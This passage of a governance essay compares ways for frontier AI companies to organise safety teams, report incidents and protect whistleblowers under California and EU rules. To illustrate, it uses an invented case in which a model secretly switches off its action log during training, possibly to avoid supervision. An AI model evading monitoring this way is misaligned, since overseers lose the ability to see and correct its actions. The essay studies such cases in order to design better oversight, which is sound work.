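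Unlike the head of risk at a British bank, a safety researcher has no personal duty to inform the state, which should make it easier for an engineer to confide in them. But the researcher may well help write the company's report, and a nervous engineer may not care that the report comes from the company rather than the researcher.

The laws also avoid part of the problem that Arlen and Kraakman described, in which a company that looks for trouble ends up paying more. The state penalties are for failing to report, making misleading statements or breaking the company's own safety rules, not for having an incident. California keeps incident reports out of public records, and under the EU code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company could still fear lawsuits or stricter regulation. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest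 company in the "large" category, so a company with a lot to hide might risk the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of the California law after its first year, concludes that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The threshold of 10^26 operations could be another weakness, because the law encourages but does not require a company to report incidents if it builds an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

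Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed going further on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
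- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one.
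- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first principle would move risk assessment to the start of training, when a safety team can still change the plan. The third would address the complaint that a company can expel its evaluators whenever it likes. The principles don't specify who inside the company should do the reporting. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The proposal would also regulate Anthropic's competitors, so others have reason to examine its details.

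### Protection for staff who speak up

California protects employees who report safety concerns but doesn't require them to report. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

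An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk may fall outside this group, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, contractors are outside it too, because legislators removed them from the bill. The list of recipients leaves out independent evaluators, so the law probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

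Within its limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps when the employer cites a breach of information policy and the employee suspects a pretext. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must also consider its chilling effect on other staff.

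In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that an employee should not have to show a danger as large as California's definition requires. They prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's 2025 federal bill, which would protect warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. In August 2026, the bill and two similar measures were still proposals.

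The EU code is less definite. It lists not retaliating against people who give the authorities information as one example of a healthy risk culture. The code's drafters thought existing legal protections were too limited. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which it did in November 2025.

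### How the companies organise safety work

The three best-known developers all separate the people who assess a model from those who decide what to do with it. The policies that they published in 2025 set out the basic structure:

| Company | Who advises | Who signs off | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams that test models and safeguards | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer must promptly tell directors about serious breaches of the safety policy |
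| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | Internal councils of senior staff | Through Google's management to the board of its parent, Alphabet |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves important decisions about training and release, and receives anonymous reports from staff who think the company has broken its safety policy. If the complaint is about the officer, it can go to a director. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. A research leader of that rank will hear about most important projects early, but may also have to judge the risks of work he wanted to do. The EU code's model arrangement would assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run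 research or product development.

OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, which the chief executive can reject. The main check is the board committee, which can halt a release, a power OpenAI confirmed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. But someone has to tell the committee that a decision needs its attention. According to Keach Hagey, a director learned of the unapproved test in India from an employee after a board meeting, not from Altman.

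Google DeepMind has an additional layer above it because it is a division of a much larger company, Alphabet. Its safety framework requires an internal body to approve the argument that a dangerous model is safe enough before the model is generally released. Alphabet's directors oversee everything from advertising to driverless cars, so they will probably see at most a short summary of that argument.

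These policies show a safety team's formal authority more clearly than its access to decisions. A team can have the right to review a finished model and still have missed the meeting, months earlier, where researchers chose a design that made the model hard to monitor.

### Schuett's three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed borrowing a structure that banks and other large companies already use. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he divides the work among three groups:

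1. Research and product teams manage the risks that their own work creates.
2. Risk and compliance staff advise those teams, set standards and monitor whether they follow them.
3. Internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

Suppose a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The research team would test it and add safeguards, and the risk team would question whether the tests were hard enough. The auditors would check whether the company had followed its own procedure, including whether the risk team saw the results in time to object.

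In the three lines of defense model, operational teams manage risks, a second group oversees how they do it, and internal auditors report to the board. Schuett argues that this could expose risks nobody is responsible for and give directors information that has not passed through the chief executive. He also admits there is little good evidence on how well the model works. Banks had versions of it before 2008, and at HBOS the second group was weak because the business divisions held the power.

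In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023, Schuett focuses on the third group. The auditors would be independent of senior management, test whether risk procedures work, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. The drawbacks he lists include extra friction and the possibility that executives capture the auditors.

Many audit heads have received orders to stay out of risky areas, which makes that second drawback look serious. A board would need to control the head of audit's job and budget, and ask each year which audits had not gone ahead. AI developers would also have trouble finding auditors who understand how models are trained, and might recruit them from the research teams under audit. An auditor who hopes to return to research in two years would then have the same reason to be lenient as auditors waiting for management jobs.

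The EU code has adopted much the same structure. It presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if it has a board committee to oversee risk, business executives who manage it, a separate executive who monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit who reports on whether these arrangements work. It also lists "access to information and knowledge" among the resources these people need, along with money and staff.

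### An engineer notices something odd

Schuett's structure doesn't specify how much a risk team should tell outsiders. To compare the options, we can use an invented case in which an engineer is watching a new model learn to write software. On day 1, the engineer notices that in 12 of 3,000 recorded attempts, the model switched off a program that logs its actions, finished the task and switched the program back on. Logging slows everything down, so the model may just have found a way to work faster, but it may also be learning to avoid supervision. The company plans to start using the model for its own research on day 12.

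### One team that advises and reports

The simplest design has one safety team that helps engineers and also informs the regulator. The best evidence for this design comes from the German data protection officers, whose contact with the authorities made them more useful to colleagues.

However, those officers chose what to tell the authorities. A team that had to report every incident might become like the American compliance officers who said colleagues were afraid to invite them to meetings. The engineer in the example might first ask a manager, who worries that a report will delay the launch and wants a few days to look into it. Suppose the safety team hears on day 6, confirms the problem and tells the regulator on day 8. It still has four days to influence the launch, but it has lost most of a week. If the manager decides that the model is only saving time, the team may never hear about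 the problem.

Defenders of the design can point to the four US agencies that got on well with inspectors general who reported to Congress. A safety team could earn similar trust, but this would take time, and one badly handled report could undo it. A company where executives already distrust the safety team should not rely on this design.

### Separate advisory and reporting teams

Under the second design, advisers work with engineers and keep their conversations confidential, while another team investigates and reports. Adams and Ferreira's model supports this design, since the chief executive in it talks freely to advisers who keep quiet. OpenAI has divided the work of its outside evaluators in a similar way.

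The engineer can now ask an adviser on day 1. Together they work out that the training rewarded speed and accidentally punished logging. By day 9, they have moved the logging program out of the model's reach and retrained the model. The reporting team checks a sample of training records each month and doesn't find the 12 attempts until day 30, when the model has been in use for more than two weeks. The regulator hears about the attempts after that, or never hears about them if the sample misses them.

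This may be good for safety if the repair worked. But nobody independent checked, before the model went into use, whether it had merely found a less visible way to avoid the log. The design could also let managers easily send every awkward question to the advisers and none to the reporting team.

A developer can give the reporting team its own access to records, as Congress did for inspectors general in 2016. That should work better at an AI developer than in most organisations, because training produces detailed logs that software can search for signs of trouble. But interpreting the logs takes context, and Apollo Research points out that developers have far more of it for their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up. A reporting team that never works with engineers would gradually have the same difficulty as outsiders. One remedy is to move people between the advisory and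 reporting teams every year or two, and to bar them from reporting on projects they advised.

Logs also contain little about what executives decided in informal conversations, so the separate reporting team would know a lot about the model but might know much less about why the company released it.

### A duty on the company when defined events occur

The third design doesn't leave individuals to choose whether to report. The company lists events that staff must always record in a register on the day someone notices them, and the law determines which of these the company must report externally. Congress took a similar approach after the 737 MAX crashes, when it required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. Europe's 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches is also similar.

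Here the engineer only has to know that switching off a log is on the list. The engineer makes an entry in the register on day 1, and the safety team sees it at once. The engineer has not accused anybody and can tell an irritated manager that the rule required the entry. By day 4, the safety team and the company's lawyers conclude that the model was probably hiding its actions and that the legal definition applies. In New York, the company would have to tell the state by day 7. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 4 and wait until day 19 to report it, a week after the model went into use.

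| Design | Safety staff learn | Regulator learns | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | Day 6 | Day 8 | The manager calls it harmless and nobody tells the team |
| Separate teams | Advisers on day 1, reporting team on day 30 | After day 30 | The reporting team never samples those records |
| Company duty | Day 1 | By day 7 in New York, day 19 in California | The company decides that the event falls outside the definition |

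The legal time limits are real, but the other dates depend on how people behave. An engineer could ignore the register too.

The weakness of the third design is that a company can argue about definitions, as Boeing's staff did over MCAS. In the example, a lawyer could say the model was being efficient, not deceptive. The company might also run fewer of the tests that tend to produce reportable results.

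A low threshold for the internal register and a higher one for outside reports would deal with part of this problem. Every attempt to switch off monitoring would go on record, even if the company decided not to report it, and an auditor could later see how the company made that decision. The law can also require companies to look for risks. The EU code requires signatories to assess risks before release and to include patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, in reports on serious incidents.

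A reporting duty on the company could also take some disputes away from individual researchers. The EU code gives less readable model reasoning as an example of information the AI Office may need in the company's report. OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking details about roughly this subject. If a company has already told a regulator about such a model design, its employees have less reason to go to the press, and executives have less reason to wonder which of them will. Of the three ways to structure the team, a company duty does most to protect the relationship between safety staff and their colleagues, if the list of events is broad enough.

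### Required sign-off, with a record of any exclusion

A duty to report incidents does not give the safety team access to decisions before they are made. A company could require the team's written approval at fixed points, for example before it starts a large training run, uses a model internally or releases it. In the example, the model could not start work on day 12 until the team had signed.

Approval needs a record that other people can check. Helen Toner had to ask for proof that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had approved the new GPT-4 features, which a shared register would have made unnecessary. The register could also record when the safety team first heard of a project, how many days it had for review, which documents managers declined to provide, and who overruled the team's advice. Transluce has agreed to publish a similar list of what it requested from OpenAI and what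 it did not get.

Approval can become a formality, especially if managers control the pay of the people who sign, as they did at Boeing. A safety researcher asked to sign the evening before a launch, with customers waiting, would find it hard to refuse. Record-keeping can lapse too. Many European organisations do not always write down why they rejected their data protection officer's advice.

Earlier deadlines would help with the first problem. Stanton reports that Anthropic says it now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research to improve future ones. A safety team could examine the model during such a period without delaying anything. The company could also let the chief executive overrule the team's refusal, but require that the board receive the reasons within a day. The team would not need a complete veto, and the executive would have to take responsibility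 openly.

Solving the second problem requires someone outside the project to read the register. The EU code already requires companies to record key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. From 2028, the auditors in Illinois could also do some of this, though their job is to check compliance with the state's law, not whether the safety team attended every important meeting. Even a well-kept register would miss informal decisions, but it would let a board compare how often the team heard about projects before and after a new reporting duty began. Researchers have rarely been able to make that comparison for any internal overseer.

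### A confidential channel beside the others

Some people will not use any of these arrangements. The engineer's manager may say that the log is unimportant and that the register is only for serious matters. A channel outside the management chain gives the engineer another option, and employees at McDonnell Douglas used one, the company's ombudsman's office.

California requires large developers to let their risk staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The employee who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any report that accuses them personally. An ordinary ombudsman has little formal power and can't promise any of this.

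Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small team. If only four people can see the training records, a report about 12 switched-off logs points to one of them. The person who receives the report could first look for the same evidence elsewhere, or order a routine check of several training runs so that nobody knows which run prompted it. The reporting channel should also be open to all engineers and contractors, not only the risk staff covered by the law, because the people who first see strange behaviour often do not work on safety.

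Fear of losing money can silence people as effectively as fear of dismissal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A confidential channel would do little for employees who believe they could lose their shares by using it, so the company would have to state in writing that they cannot lose them that way.

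Managers could also use the channel to send away problems they do not want to discuss, much as they might use a separate advisory team. For that reason, a report that matches an event on the company's list should still go into the register, without the reporter's name. The engineer could decide whether to be named, but not whether the company acts. Some people would stay silent on those terms, as some students did when universities made reporting compulsory, but most engineers who report a strange result probably want somebody to look into it.
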